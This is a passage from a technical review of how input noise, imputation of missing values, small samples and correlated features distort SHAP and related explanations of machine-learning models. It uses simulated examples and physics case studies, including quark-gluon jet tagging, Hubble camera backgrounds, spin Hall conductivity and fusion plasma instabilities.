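2. Rescale the results so that, within each case, the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. Do the same with the true sensitivities, and subtract the mean squared difference between the two from 1.

A perfect explanation scores 1. In tests with random data, the score was about 0.55.

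Three of the methods estimate how much the prediction changes when an input changes: the model's gradient, an average of gradients over similar cases, and a local version of ALE. Their scores generally fell with the model's accuracy as the noise increased. On the furnace data, the scores for LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, stayed roughly constant as long as the model predicted well, and a little noise improved them. Kantz and colleagues suggest that the noise smoothed the gradients, which is plausible because a boosted-tree model's predictions change in steps.

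SHAP scored poorly even without noise, as did LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases. Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours methods that measure sensitivity, whereas SHAP measures contribution. But the first scoring step causes a more basic problem.

Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂, a model has learned it perfectly, and both inputs are uniform between −5 and 5. Both true sensitivities are 1, so multiplying them by the inputs gives x₁ and x₂. The SHAP values are already x₁ and x₂, so the same multiplication gives x₁² and x₂². For a case with inputs of −4 and 1, the true result is larger for the second input, but the squared SHAP value is larger for the first, so the score is 0. Over all cases, these perfect SHAP values score an average of 0.5, no better than a coin toss. They would score 1 if they were not multiplied by the inputs.

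SHAP values and sensitivities also differ for curved functions. At the bottom of the curve x², the sensitivity is zero but the SHAP value is at its most negative. The furnace experiment compares SHAP values with sensitivities, which SHAP isn't meant to estimate, so it doesn't show that noise makes SHAP unreliable.

The link between accuracy and the other explanations is more informative, but it depends on clean evaluation data. When training noise shrinks a slope, the model predicts less accurately from clean inputs, so the drop in accuracy is a sign of the problem. A laboratory that tests its model with the same noisy instruments would miss this sign.

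*Effect of Features Burdened with Classical Error, Misclassifications, Berkson Error, and Group-Summary* compares more kinds of input error, including group averages assigned to individual cases. Its simulations used five kinds of model, from generalized linear models to neural networks, each tuned separately for every dataset. The errors generally reduced accuracy and could greatly change the ranking and estimated contribution of the strongest inputs, in ways that depended on the type of error and the model.

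These importance results use permutation importance, which measures a loss of accuracy, so they do not translate directly to SHAP. In a linear model with one noisy input and an SNR of 1, permutation importance falls to 50% of its error-free value, while the mean absolute SHAP value falls to 71%.

Simulations can also test corrections. The LatentNN method described earlier treats the true inputs as unknowns but doesn't work with decision trees. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026) takes a similar approach for Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that adds up many small trees. The paper shows that ignoring input errors can seriously distort what researchers infer from a model.

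### Too few cases or too few inputs

Medical researchers usually expect a model to predict well before they discuss which inputs matter. Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, tested this assumption by making models worse in two ways. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 independent inputs, whose coefficients were proportional to 1, 2, 3, ..., 20. A case belonged to class 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeded a threshold.

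They trained random forests on smaller and smaller samples. Separately, they kept all the cases but removed inputs, starting with the most important. At each stage, they compared the ranking of the inputs with the original ranking. They ranked the inputs by a measure older than SHAP, how well splits on each input separated the classes, averaged over 100 bootstrap samples.

With fewer cases, the ranking changed slowly until the AUC had fallen to about 0.8, then rapidly. With fewer inputs, the ranking of the remaining ones stayed about as stable at an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7 as at higher values. Two of the forests show the contrast:

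| Training data | AUC | Importance values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases, all 20 inputs | 0.68 | Highly variable, with no clear order |
| 10,000 cases, the 10 weakest inputs | 0.62 | Less variable, with most neighbouring ranks clearly different |

The less accurate forest had the better ranking. The ten weakest inputs account for only 13% of the variance of the weighted sum, so no model could predict well from them alone. The missing inputs act like noise in the target, but they are independent of the remaining inputs, so this noise doesn't bias the ranking toward any of them. The forest trained on the weakest inputs has a low AUC because the best achievable accuracy is low, whereas the forest with ten cases has a low AUC because it estimates f poorly.

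Lee and colleagues also calculated why small samples do so much damage, using a version with yes-or-no inputs. To learn that one input has a larger coefficient than another, a model needs cases close to the threshold, where the larger coefficient is enough to change the class and the smaller one isn't. Among these decisive cases, it needs at least one with only the first input present and one with only the second. With d decisive cases, the probability of having both is

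$$1-2\left(\tfrac34\right)^d+\left(\tfrac12\right)^d$$

This is 12.5% for two decisive cases and 89% for ten. Lee and colleagues estimate the share of decisive cases as the gap between the two coefficients, after scaling all the coefficients to add up to 1. For adjacent inputs in the ranking of 20, the gap is 1/210. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 48 decisive cases on average. A sample of 100 would have a 38% chance of containing at least one, and the model can't order these inputs with fewer than two.

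In three of six real medical datasets, removing inputs preserved the ranking better than removing cases did, and in the other three it did worse. Only two of these differences were statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions. The true ranking was unknown, so the ranking from the full dataset served as the reference.

Correlated inputs probably explain part of the difference from the simulation. Removing an input shifts some of its credit to the inputs correlated with it, which changes their order. When Lee and colleagues first removed highly correlated inputs from five of the datasets, the results moved towards those of the simulation in 16 of 20 comparisons. A weak model can therefore still rank its inputs correctly if the sample is large and the missing causes are unrelated to the recorded inputs. The second condition is hard to check because nobody recorded the missing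 causes.

### Thousands of irrelevant inputs

*ChaosMining* (2024) is a set of tests in which the researchers know which inputs matter. In its standard numerical test, a formula calculates the target from a few inputs, and another 100 inputs are random numbers. A neural network learns from 80% of the 10,000 cases. An explanation method then ranks the inputs, and its precision is the share of the relevant inputs that it places at the top.

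The precision of the explanations closely followed the accuracy of the network. Both generally improved with more cases, fewer irrelevant inputs and less noise in the target. Wider networks predicted worse, perhaps because they had more capacity to memorise noise. Of the four explanation methods, the simple gradient was the most precise. The four included DeepLift, which is the basis of a common program for approximating SHAP values in neural networks, but not SHAP itself.

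In this test, the inputs are independent random numbers and there are many cases, so the guarantee for independent inputs suggests that accuracy should be a good guide. Biological data often have far more inputs than cases, and many of the inputs are correlated. *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* (Claborne, Flores and colleagues, 2026) applies the SHAP program based on DeepLift to such a dataset. It had 60 samples of human lung cells, half of them infected with influenza. The inputs were the amounts of 2,146 proteins and 120 metabolites, which are small molecules such as sugars. One part of the network processed the proteins, another the metabolites, and a final part combined the results to predict infection.

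They added between 100 and 4,000 random inputs to the metabolites, retrained the network and compared the SHAP ranking of the original metabolites with the ranking from a network without the added inputs. They measured agreement with a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. To see how much the ranking changed by chance, they also compared pairs of networks that differed only in their random seed. They repeated each comparison ten times.

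In networks with 128 units in each protein layer, the agreement between rankings fell steadily as the number of random inputs grew, but it stayed fairly high, and accuracy on the test samples remained nearly perfect. Making the metabolite part larger and the protein part smaller as random inputs were added kept the rankings more stable but reduced accuracy.

With 512 units in each protein layer, rankings were instead more stable when the layer sizes stayed fixed. Claborne and colleagues suggest that a network's size affects how easily it can exploit irrelevant inputs, but they did not find a rule for choosing the size.

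Rankings also varied a lot between training runs. Some molecules with a high average rank fell to the middle in individual runs, and some that usually ranked low occasionally came near the top. Claborne and colleagues grouped the top molecules by biological function to check whether the network was just switching between molecules with the same role, which would be harmless. But the ten most important functions also tended to differ between runs.

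Nearly perfect accuracy is weak evidence that an explanation is right here, because different explanations can lead to equally good predictions. The test set had only about 15 samples, and with so many inputs, many different combinations of molecules can distinguish infected cells from healthy ones. The top 10% of molecules differed between networks, but a random forest trained on only the top 10% from one of them still had an average AUC of 0.98 to 1.0.

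The experiment measures consistency more than correctness. The random inputs are known to be irrelevant, but nobody knows the true order of the real molecules, so even the ranking from the network without random inputs may be wrong.

### How to fill in missing values

Analysts often impute, or estimate, values that are missing because, for example, an instrument failed or a patient skipped a test. Imputed values are usually somewhat wrong, and the type of error they add to the inputs depends on the imputation method.

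The soil example, in which growth depends on moisture but not on humidity, shows how much the imputation method can matter. Moisture and humidity again each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The random part of growth also has a variance of 1. Suppose the moisture probe is exact but half of its readings are missing at random. The table shows what a linear model learns from unlimited data after each of five kinds of imputation.

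| Replacement for a missing moisture reading | Mean squared error of the replacements | Coefficient of moisture | Coefficient of humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average moisture | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Best estimate from humidity | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Random draw, given humidity | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Best estimate from humidity and growth | 0.26 | 1.58 | −0.47 |
| Random draw, given humidity and growth | 0.53 | 1 | 0 |

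If the analyst fills the gaps with the average, humidity provides the only information about moisture in half of the cases, so the model relies on it. Humidity then has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.47 and moisture has 0.21, so the two features are ranked in the wrong order.

The best estimate of moisture from humidity and growth is the most accurate replacement, but it makes the effect of moisture 58% too steep and makes humidity seem harmful. The estimate uses the plant's growth, including its random part, so the replacement values predict growth better than real moisture readings would. Random draws based on the same information have twice the squared error but give the right coefficients, because they reproduce the spread of the true values and their relationships with humidity and growth, which the model learns from.

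The most accurate imputation therefore may not give the most accurate explanation. Imputing the best estimate from humidity alone also gives the right coefficients, but only because the effect is linear. If the effect were curved, the spread missing from the imputed values would distort the estimated curve, as Berkson error does.

### Prediction error and SHAP error

In *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of accuracy on real data. They randomly removed 20% to 80% of the values from four datasets, filled the gaps in different ways, and repeated each experiment ten times. Their reference was a linear regression trained on the complete data. The SHAP error is the mean squared difference between a model's SHAP values and those of the reference.

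The table gives some of their results for house prices in California. missForest estimates missing values with random forests. DIMV estimates them from the other inputs, assuming that all the inputs are normally distributed.

| Method | Prediction error, 20% missing | SHAP error, 20% missing | Prediction error, 80% missing | SHAP error, 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.254 | 0.175 | 0.243 | 0.136 |
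| missForest | 0.174 | 0.061 | 0.233 | 0.098 |
| DIMV | 0.239 | 0.054 | 0.260 | 0.073 |
| XGBoost without imputation | 0.223 | 0.354 | 0.231 | 0.346 |

DIMV had the smallest SHAP error at both levels, although other methods predicted better. With 80% of the values missing, XGBoost predicted best and had the largest SHAP error.

Vo and colleagues conclude that XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values, which sends them down one branch of each split, can seriously distort explanations. The California results don't establish this, because the reference SHAP values come from a linear regression, and those of a boosted-tree model would differ from them even with complete data. XGBoost's SHAP error also hardly changed between 20% and 80% missing values, which suggests that most of it came from the difference between the models. Comparing XGBoost's SHAP values with those from XGBoost trained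 on complete data would have separated the two causes.

The evidence against XGBoost is somewhat stronger in a smaller diabetes dataset, where its SHAP error rose from 0.063 to 0.224 as the share of missing values grew, while DIMV's rose from 0.016 to 0.050. Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because several methods had about the same California prediction errors with 80% of the values missing as with 20%, a surprising result that the paper doesn't explain.

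Vo and colleagues also show that in a linear regression with one input, a case whose value was replaced by the average gets a SHAP value of zero. So if half of the values are missing from the data used for the explanation, the mean absolute SHAP value is about half as large, even when the slope is right. They argue that missing training values can instead make SHAP values larger, because imputing the average reduces the input's variance, the denominator of the slope. But if the values are missing at random, the covariance in the numerator falls by the same proportion on average. The slope can be too steep or too shallow in any one sample, but it has no general tendency to increase.

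### Accurate classifiers with distorted SHAP values

*The impact of imputation quality on machine learning classifiers for datasets* (Shadbahr, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of judging imputation. The usual way is to measure how close the imputed values are to the true ones. Another is to compare the whole distribution of the imputed data, including the relationships between inputs, with that of the original data.

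The method that did best by one standard could do worst by the other. In one simulated dataset, replacing missing values with the average generally gave the values closest to the true ones. MICE repeatedly predicts each input from the others and can produce several different completed datasets. Its values were the furthest from the true ones, but it generally reproduced the overall distribution best. The average is a safe guess for a single value, but using it for many values leaves the data with too little spread and weakens the correlations between inputs.

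The imputation method had only a small effect on how well classifiers predicted, much smaller than the effect of the share of missing values in the test data. To test whether imputation also affected the explanations, Shadbahr and colleagues used a simulated dataset of 1,000 cases in which all 25 inputs were equally important by design. For each type of classifier, they compared two models that predicted well, one trained on well-imputed data and the other on poorly imputed data. They expected each input's SHAP values to be distributed symmetrically, so they treated skewness as a sign of distortion.

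| Classifier | Poor imputation method | Inputs with less skewed SHAP values after MICE |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Average value | 21 of 25 |
| NGBoost | GAIN | 19 of 25 |
| XGBoost | GAIN | 15 of 25 |

NGBoost is a boosting method that predicts probability distributions, and GAIN imputes values with a neural network. The XGBoost result is weak evidence, because a fair coin tossed 25 times gives 15 or more heads about 21% of the time. The other two results are much less likely to be due to chance, although the 25 inputs of one model are not independent experiments.

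Skewness is also an incomplete measure of distortion. It would not change if imputation halved every SHAP value, and it would not reveal whether credit had moved from one input to another. The experiment shows that two classifiers can both predict well while one has more distorted SHAP values, but it doesn't measure how wrong a ranking based on those values would be.

### Uncertainty from imputation

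If an analyst imputes each missing value only once and then treats the guesses as measurements, the confidence intervals will be too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty about the missing values. Multiple imputation avoids this by creating several completed datasets with different random guesses.

Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, combined multiple imputation with the refitting method of Molnar and colleagues. They refitted the model on bootstrap samples of each completed dataset and calculated a PD curve, SHAP importance or permutation importance each time. They then pooled the results with a rule from the statistician Donald Rubin. For m completed datasets, the total variance is

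$$T=\overline W+\left(1+\frac1m\right)B$$

where W̄ is the average variance within a completed dataset, and B is the variance between the estimates from different datasets. A single imputation provides no estimate of B.

The experiments used samples of 1,000 cases from two known functions, one linear and one nonlinear, with 10%, 20% or 40% of the values missing from the affected inputs. Each experiment ran 1,000 times to measure how often a 95% interval contained the correct value, defined as the average explanation from 10,000 repetitions with complete data. This comparison isolates the effect of missing values but does not test whether the model's explanation matches the known function.

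With XGBoost, only multiple imputation usually came close to 95% coverage. Replacing missing values with the average gave particularly poor coverage for SHAP and permutation importance. MissForest, used as a single imputation method, also generally had coverage below 95% when many values were missing. PD curves had little bias under any of the methods, but the intervals from single imputation were too narrow.

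The SHAP importance of the inputs showed more bias. For the linear function, imputing the average made the inputs look less important than they were, and MissForest made them look more important. Golchian and Wright suggest that MissForest overfitted to the important inputs because they had let it use the target to estimate missing values. Likewise, in the soil example, the best estimate from humidity and growth exaggerates the effect of moisture. Multiple imputation should keep the randomness but still use the target, because random draws that ignore the target weaken the effect.

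Multiple imputation's intervals sometimes contained the correct value more often than intervals from complete data did. Golchian and Wright attribute this to two errors that cancel, with MICE overestimating the variance and the bootstrap underestimating it. These errors might not cancel on other data.

In a final test, Golchian and Wright used the chemical properties of 1,599 Portuguese red wines to predict their quality ratings. They removed 40% of the values at random and compared the results with those from the complete data.

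| Data | Mean squared prediction error | Importance of alcohol | Confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.41 | Highest of all inputs | Used as the reference |
| Multiple imputation | 0.42 | Similar to the complete data | Generally wider |
| Average value | 0.48 | Far too low | Generally narrower |

In the complete data, the PD curve for alcohol showed quality rising until about 12% alcohol and then levelling off. Multiple imputation gave a curve close to this. Imputing the average also gave a similar curve between 9% and 12%, but a less accurate one for very weak and very strong wines, because it had replaced many extreme values with ordinary ones. Its confidence band was still narrower than the complete-data band at most alcohol levels.

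## Explanations checked against known physics

When researchers simulate a physical system, they can compute SHAP values for both the true law and a model trained on the simulated data. Any difference between the two explanations then comes from the model. Researchers working with real measurements can't do this, but they can compare an explanation with established theory, make a new calculation or run an experiment. Each of these checks tests only part of what the explanation implies.

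### An oscillator with a known equation

The simplest case is a Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a ball in a valley with two dips. Friction slows the ball, and a regular force pushes it back and forth. Its position x follows the equation

$$\ddot x+\delta\dot x-x+x^3=\gamma\cos(\omega t)$$

where ẋ is the velocity, ẍ is the acceleration, δ is the strength of the friction, and γ is the strength of the push, which repeats every 5.2 units of time. Grosche (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Machine Learning Explainability for Regression Tasks in Physical Systems*, trained neural networks to predict the ball's position and velocity from its starting position, its starting velocity and the time elapsed. Grosche then computed SHAP values for the networks and for a numerical solution of the equation.

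With strong friction, the ball soon settles into one dip and rocks there in time with the push. The equation's SHAP values match this behavior. The starting position and velocity mattered most for where the ball ended up, and the time mattered most for its final velocity. A deep network's SHAP values looked almost identical, although its predictions were off by about a third on average. Its worst errors came at early times, before the ball had settled. Grosche compared the plots by eye and reported no measure of how closely they agree. This is still a fairer test than the steel furnace experiment, because it compares two sets of SHAP values rather than SHAP values and sensitivities.

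The agreement depended on noise-free data, three inputs that varied independently, and a network large enough to learn the motion. A shallow network learned which dip the ball would reach but not that it keeps rocking there. Its SHAP values gave time little importance, which accurately described the network but not the ball's motion.

In another test, the networks also received the ball's starting energy, which follows from its starting position and velocity. The equation doesn't use this input, so its SHAP value for the equation was zero. The deep network did use it, mainly at high energies, and its SHAP values for that network reflected this. Adding a column of random numbers instead caused almost no distortion, so the distortion came from the dependence between the inputs.

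Two further tests show how a summary or a plot can mislead even when the SHAP values describe the exact equation. In the first, the push varied in strength. Its mean absolute SHAP value was small, so a ranking would have hidden the sharp rise in its individual SHAP values near γ = 0.8, where the push becomes strong enough to carry the ball from one dip to the other. In the second, the simulated times were far apart, and the SHAP values for time rose and fell with the wrong period. Time steps a fifth as long gave the correct period of 5.2.

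With weak friction, even SHAP values computed from the equation itself showed no clear pattern for the starting position and velocity, because the ball can keep crossing between the dips. A SHAP plot that looks like noise can therefore accurately describe a complicated system.

### Quark and gluon jets

Particle collisions produce quarks and gluons, which turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. Physicists want to know which jets came from quarks and which from gluons. Theory predicts that gluon jets tend to be wider and contain more particles, because gluons carry more of the charge that the strong nuclear force acts on.

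Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026), in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, trained a small network on four properties of simulated jets: the number of particles, the jet's width, and two measures of how the particles share the jet's momentum. The SHAP values for the number of particles agreed with theory. Surprisingly, the SHAP values for width pointed towards gluons when jets were narrow, although narrow jets are typical of quarks.

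Vent and colleagues attribute the reversed sign to marginal SHAP, which varies the width as if it were independent of the number of particles. But the sign can also reverse when both the model and its SHAP values are right. Suppose width and particle number have a correlation of 0.8, and their correlations with being a quark jet are −0.4 and −0.6. With all variables scaled to a variance of 1, the best linear model has a coefficient of −0.78 for particle number and +0.22 for width. In this example, wide jets are less likely to be quark jets overall, but more likely among jets with the same number of particles. The paper doesn't report a comparison of narrow and wide jets with equal particle numbers, which would show whether this happens in the simulated data.

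To remove the problem, Vent and colleagues replaced the width with a ratio of two width measures that is almost uncorrelated with particle number. The direction of the ratio's SHAP values made physical sense. But the network's AUC also rose from 0.863 to 0.872, so the ratio added some new information. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the correlation.

The four remaining inputs were still correlated, and their explanations were unstable. C₀.₂, one of the momentum measures, ranked first among the four. In a larger set of correlated inputs, particle number ranked first and the direction of C₀.₂'s effect reversed.

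The final network had three nearly uncorrelated inputs: particle number, the width ratio, and a momentum measure minus the part of it that varies in proportion to particle number and width. Particle number now ranked clearly first, as theory suggests. The subtraction partly determined this result, because it left the shared information with particle number. Subtracting from particle number the part that C₀.₂ predicts would instead have left the shared information with C₀.₂. Networks with a single input give better evidence for the order, with an AUC of 0.84 for particle number and 0.79 for C₀.₂.

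The check used jets simulated by a program called Pythia, so an explanation can be right about those jets and still be partly wrong about real ones. The AUC of a network with seven inputs fell from 0.874 to 0.796 on jets from another program, Herwig, which models differently how quarks and gluons turn into particles.

### Background light in a Hubble camera

*Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (Clark, Avila and colleagues, 2026) studies real measurements from the Hubble Space Telescope's far-ultraviolet camera. The camera's images contain unwanted background from the glow of the upper atmosphere, the warm detector and other sources. The background level often varies tenfold between exposures. The team trained a separate random forest for each of the camera's filters and prisms, using a total of 8,640 exposures. The 23 inputs included the Sun's height above the horizon,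 the detector's temperature and the date.

For each input, they plotted the SHAP values of all exposures and drew a band covering 90% of them, smoothed along the horizontal axis. They treat any line that fits inside the band as compatible with the result. Where the band is wide or the points form isolated spikes, they advise great caution, even if the trend looks strong. Wide bands and isolated spikes occurred most often at the ends of an input's range.

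The band is a useful warning, but a real interaction also widens it, as with the fertiliser that helps in acid soil and harms in alkaline soil. A model without interactions would have a band of almost no width, even if all its slopes were wrong. The band also comes from a single model per filter, so it doesn't show the variation between refits.

Comparing the curves with known physics provides information that the bands can't. In filters sensitive to atmospheric glow, the predicted background increased sharply once the Sun was above the horizon (0°). The model had no information about what 0° means, and the jump was much less clear in the raw data. In one filter where the detector causes most of the background, the curve rose steeply at about 24 °C, close to the 25 °C at which earlier measurements had shown a marked increase in detector noise.

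Other curves did not match expectations. Several filters had more background when Hubble was in a higher orbit, and some had more when there were fewer sunspots, although a more active Sun should make the atmosphere glow more. Clark and colleagues have no explanation for the sunspot result. They suggest that a higher orbit may make the telescope look through more atmosphere, because the horizon is lower. But Hubble's height has changed so steadily that the model can hardly separate its effect from that of the date. Anything else that changed over the same period, such as the ageing of the camera, could produce the same curve.

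Their training method could also have made the SHAP curves too steep. To stop the model from predicting values too close to the average, they drew the faintest and brightest exposures five to six times as often as typical ones. Suppose that under certain conditions half of the exposures have a typical background and half have the highest one. After this weighting, about 85% of the draws have the highest background, which pushes the prediction up.

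They also multiplied every input by a random number between 0.99 and 1.01. This leaves a solar height of 0° unchanged, so it doesn't blur the jump at the horizon. But they recorded the date as a count of days, now around 61,000, so a 1% change moves it by about 600 days, which would make an abrupt change in the camera look gradual.

By their own measure, 3% to 27% of the variation in background remained unexplained, and they note that SHAP identifies causes only within the model. Applying a second explanation method to the same data doesn't remove this limit. In *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes*, Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler (2026) used both SHAP and retraining without some inputs to study a network that predicts how small weather systems move heat and moisture up and down. They suggest that the network's use of conditions at distant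 heights reflects weather fronts and outbreaks of cold air, but neither method tests this.

### Platinum in a model of the spin Hall effect

In some materials, an electric current drives electrons with opposite spins to opposite sides. This is the spin Hall effect, and the spin Hall conductivity measures its strength. Calculating it for one compound takes about 1,000 hours of processor time, so researchers train models on existing calculations to find promising materials.

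In *Auditing Machine-Learning Models and Their Training Data with Explainability and First-Principles Verification*, Mahshook and Banerjee (2026) used such a model to test both the explanation and the training data. They started with published calculations for 9,249 compounds and reduced them to 7,513 different compositions, generally keeping the most stable crystal structure of each. They used about 5,260 compositions for training, 750 for validation and 1,503 for testing. A random forest predicted the Box-Cox-transformed conductivity from 211 inputs, all derived from the chemical formula. Its average error on the test set was 114.5 in the usual units, slightly lower than the errors of two earlier networks that also used the crystal structure.

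The share of a compound's valence electrons that are in p orbitals had a high mean absolute SHAP value and stayed near the top of the ranking across 20 bootstrap samples. This seemed to make physical sense, because theory links the spin Hall effect to the mixing of p and d orbitals. But the p share had large positive SHAP values in compounds with platinum and smaller ones in compounds with other heavy elements, which suggested another reason for its high ranking. Platinum compounds dominate the high end of the training data, and platinum has no valence p electrons, so a low p share is partly a sign of platinum.

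Mahshook and Banerjee tested this on the compounds that contain heavy elements. The PD curve for the p share had a gradient of 3.7 on the transformed scale. They then shuffled the p shares among the platinum compounds to break the link between p share and platinum content, and the gradient fell to 0.53.

The drop in gradient from 3.7 to 0.53 is hard to interpret because a standard PD calculation overwrites the p share in every reference case, so shuffling it beforehand can't change the curve. The two plots must come from some other procedure, perhaps one that plots each compound's own prediction against its p share. If so, the gradient of 3.7 includes the effects of everything that varies with the p share, as in an M-plot, and 0.53 is closer to the effect of the p share alone.

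Shuffling also breaks the link between the p share and all the other inputs, not only platinum. Repeating the test with iridium or tungsten compounds would show whether platinum is special. The shuffled data describe impossible materials, since a compound's formula fixes its p share.

A second model, a Gaussian process, showed the same pattern. It fits a smooth function, so it tends to make different errors from a random forest. Mahshook and Banerjee reasonably conclude that the pattern comes from the data and the chosen inputs, not from one algorithm. But both models were trained on the same compounds, targets and inputs, so their agreement can't show what causes a high conductivity. Their predicted values also agreed only loosely. For pure platinum, the random forest predicted 1,604 and the Gaussian process 835.

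### The platinum-free compound

If the forest relies on signs of platinum, its predictions should be too low for platinum-free compounds with high conductivity. Mahshook and Banerjee checked this with new calculations using density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical method also used for the published values. The table gives the highest conductivity over a wide range of electron energies and the highest near the Fermi level, the energy that matters most in a working device.

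| Compound | Random forest | New calculation, wide range | New calculation, near the Fermi level |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPt₈ | 1,452 | 1,393 | 1,393 |
| BiPt | 814 | 1,229 | 883 |
| LiIr | 1,141 | 1,826 | 1,826 |
| HgOsPb₂ | 717 | 2,703 | 2,703 |
| HfC | 695 | 120 | 120 |
| K₂Pb₂O₃ | 11 | 84.6 | 2.5 |

The conductivity of HgOsPb₂, which contains no platinum, is 3.8 times what the forest predicted. The Gaussian process's confidence score did not distinguish this poor prediction from the forest's good prediction for VPt₈, since it was 0.87 for both compounds.

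This result fits the platinum explanation, but it would be likely even if that explanation were wrong. Models generally underestimate the highest values, and none of the forest's predictions for about 40,000 further compositions exceeded 2,000. Training on a transformed target also lowers high predictions. With a logarithm, for example, a model that averages two similar compounds at 100 and 900 predicts 300 instead of 500. Both effects apply to platinum compounds too. The forest predicted 132 for V₃Pt, compared with 440 in the literature, and 903 for platinum-free Ta₃Sn, compared with 620.

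A test on many compounds gave only weak support. Mahshook and Banerjee raised the predictions for platinum-free compounds with heavy elements by 20% and ranked the test set again. Of the 25 compounds with a conductivity of at least 1,000, the number in the top 150 rose from 17 to 19, and in the top 200 from 20 to 21. With a conductivity threshold of 500, the change made the longer lists worse. Mahshook and Banerjee present this as a diagnostic test, not as a correction for others to use.

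The evidence therefore suggests that the problem is dependent inputs, made worse by a shortage of platinum-free compounds with high values. It is still uncertain how much this affects the predictions. Comparing the average errors of platinum and platinum-free test compounds with similar predictions would measure the effect better than examining one striking compound.

### The training value for hafnium carbide

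For hafnium carbide (HfC), the training value itself seemed to be wrong. It was 3.62, but the forest predicted 695. A new calculation gave 120, about 33 times the training value, so Mahshook and Banerjee concluded that both the training value and the prediction were wrong. Hafnium's heaviness probably raised the prediction, but HfC has few electron states near the Fermi level to produce a strong effect.

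The target error is more serious on a logarithmic scale than in the original units. In the original units, the training value is off by 116, about the size of a typical prediction error, while the forest is off by 575. On a logarithmic scale, the training value is off by 3.5 and the forest by 1.8. A logarithmic transform gives more weight to errors in small values, so it can make a model more sensitive to mistakes like this one. Even so, one wrong value among more than 5,000 would barely change a PD curve or a ranking, though many wrong values with a common cause could change both.

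One recalculation also isn't enough to show which of two calculations is wrong. For K₂Pb₂O₃, the two columns of new results differ by a factor of 34 only because they cover different energies, so a difference in method could produce a gap as large as the one for HfC. Mahshook and Banerjee state that their wide-range value follows the convention of the published data. They could have tested this with BiPt and K₂Pb₂O₃, which were in the test set and so had published values, but their table doesn't list those values. Published calculations also differ for another compound, W₃Ta, with values of 1,011 and 2,250.

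Mahshook and Banerjee call the HfC value a probable error, and that level of confidence seems right. Repeating the calculation with the original settings would help settle the question. Estimating how common such errors are would require recalculating a random sample of compounds, because checking only those with the largest gaps finds errors efficiently but exaggerates their frequency.

### An experiment on fusion plasma

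In *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict tearing modes, magnetic instabilities that degrade the hot plasma in a fusion device. They trained it on data from 6,050 plasma pulses in DIII-D, a doughnut-shaped research device, and tested it on the machine during 11 new pulses. Its forecasts were right in nine of them. In three of those nine, the control system responded to a warning by redirecting microwave heating, and no tearing mode appeared under conditions that had produced one before.

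In a fusion study, SHAP analysis suggested that the plasma's core electron temperature and the way its rotation peaks towards the centre mattered most, while high density made the plasma slightly less stable. AIP's *Peering inside the machine learning black box for fusion experiments* (2026) describes such results as possible clues to new physical relationships.

The experiment tested the forecasts more than the explanation. The network used in the experiment took both profiles, which are curves of quantities such as temperature and density from the centre of the plasma to its edge, and single numbers such as the heating power and the overall plasma pressure. The single numbers had large SHAP values that made the other inputs hard to interpret, so Farre-Kaga and colleagues explained a second network that used only seven profiles. Its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.85 for the first. Leaving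 out the single numbers doesn't remove their influence from the data, because SHAP can credit that influence to the profiles instead. The seven profiles also included pressure, which depends largely on density and temperature.

The choice of reference cases also limits the conclusion. Farre-Kaga and colleagues used the 11 pulses themselves as the reference, and most of these had similar overall pressures. They note that pressure would have dominated the explanation if they had compared these pulses with ordinary ones, whose pressure is about a third lower. The ranking therefore describes how the 11 pulses differed from each other rather than what makes plasmas unstable in general.

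Errors in the input profiles are another possible problem, because the profiles were estimated by a second machine-learning model. If that model makes related errors in several profiles, credit could shift from one profile to another, and the analysis did not measure this. A direct test of the rotation claim would change the plasma's rotation while keeping its temperature and density constant.

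## Tests for distortion by noise

A researcher who can't check an explanation against theory or a new experiment can still test it with a single dataset. In most of these tests, the researcher deliberately alters the data and retrains the model. The most informative tests also require measuring some of the cases a second time.

### Comparing inputs with pure noise

A model fitted to a limited sample gives some importance to almost every input, even one unrelated to the target. One way to measure this spurious importance is to shuffle the targets among the cases, retrain the model with the same settings, record each input's mean absolute SHAP value, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. The other is to keep the targets as they are and add a shuffled copy of each input to the training data. BorutaSHAP, a program listed in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*,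 combines this second method with Shapley values. An input passes either test if its importance is higher than nearly all the values that noise produces.

Random inputs and shuffled targets can give different baselines. In the earlier example of a line fitted to 100 plants, each unit of water adds 2 cm and growth varies at random with a standard deviation of 3 cm. A random input with the same spread as water has a mean absolute SHAP value below 0.47 cm in 95% of samples. With shuffled targets, this limit rises to 0.56 cm because shuffling also turns the effect of water into noise. If the inputs explained 90% of the variance in growth, the limit from shuffled targets would be about three times too high, and weak but real effects would fail the test.

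For boosted trees, the limit from shuffled targets can also be too low. Many programs stop training when the validation error stops falling, which may happen almost at once if there is nothing to learn. Shuffled copies avoid both problems because they compete with the real inputs in the same model. With 50 independent, irrelevant inputs, though, the chance that at least one exceeds a 95% limit is 92%, so comparing each input with the highest-ranked copy is safer.

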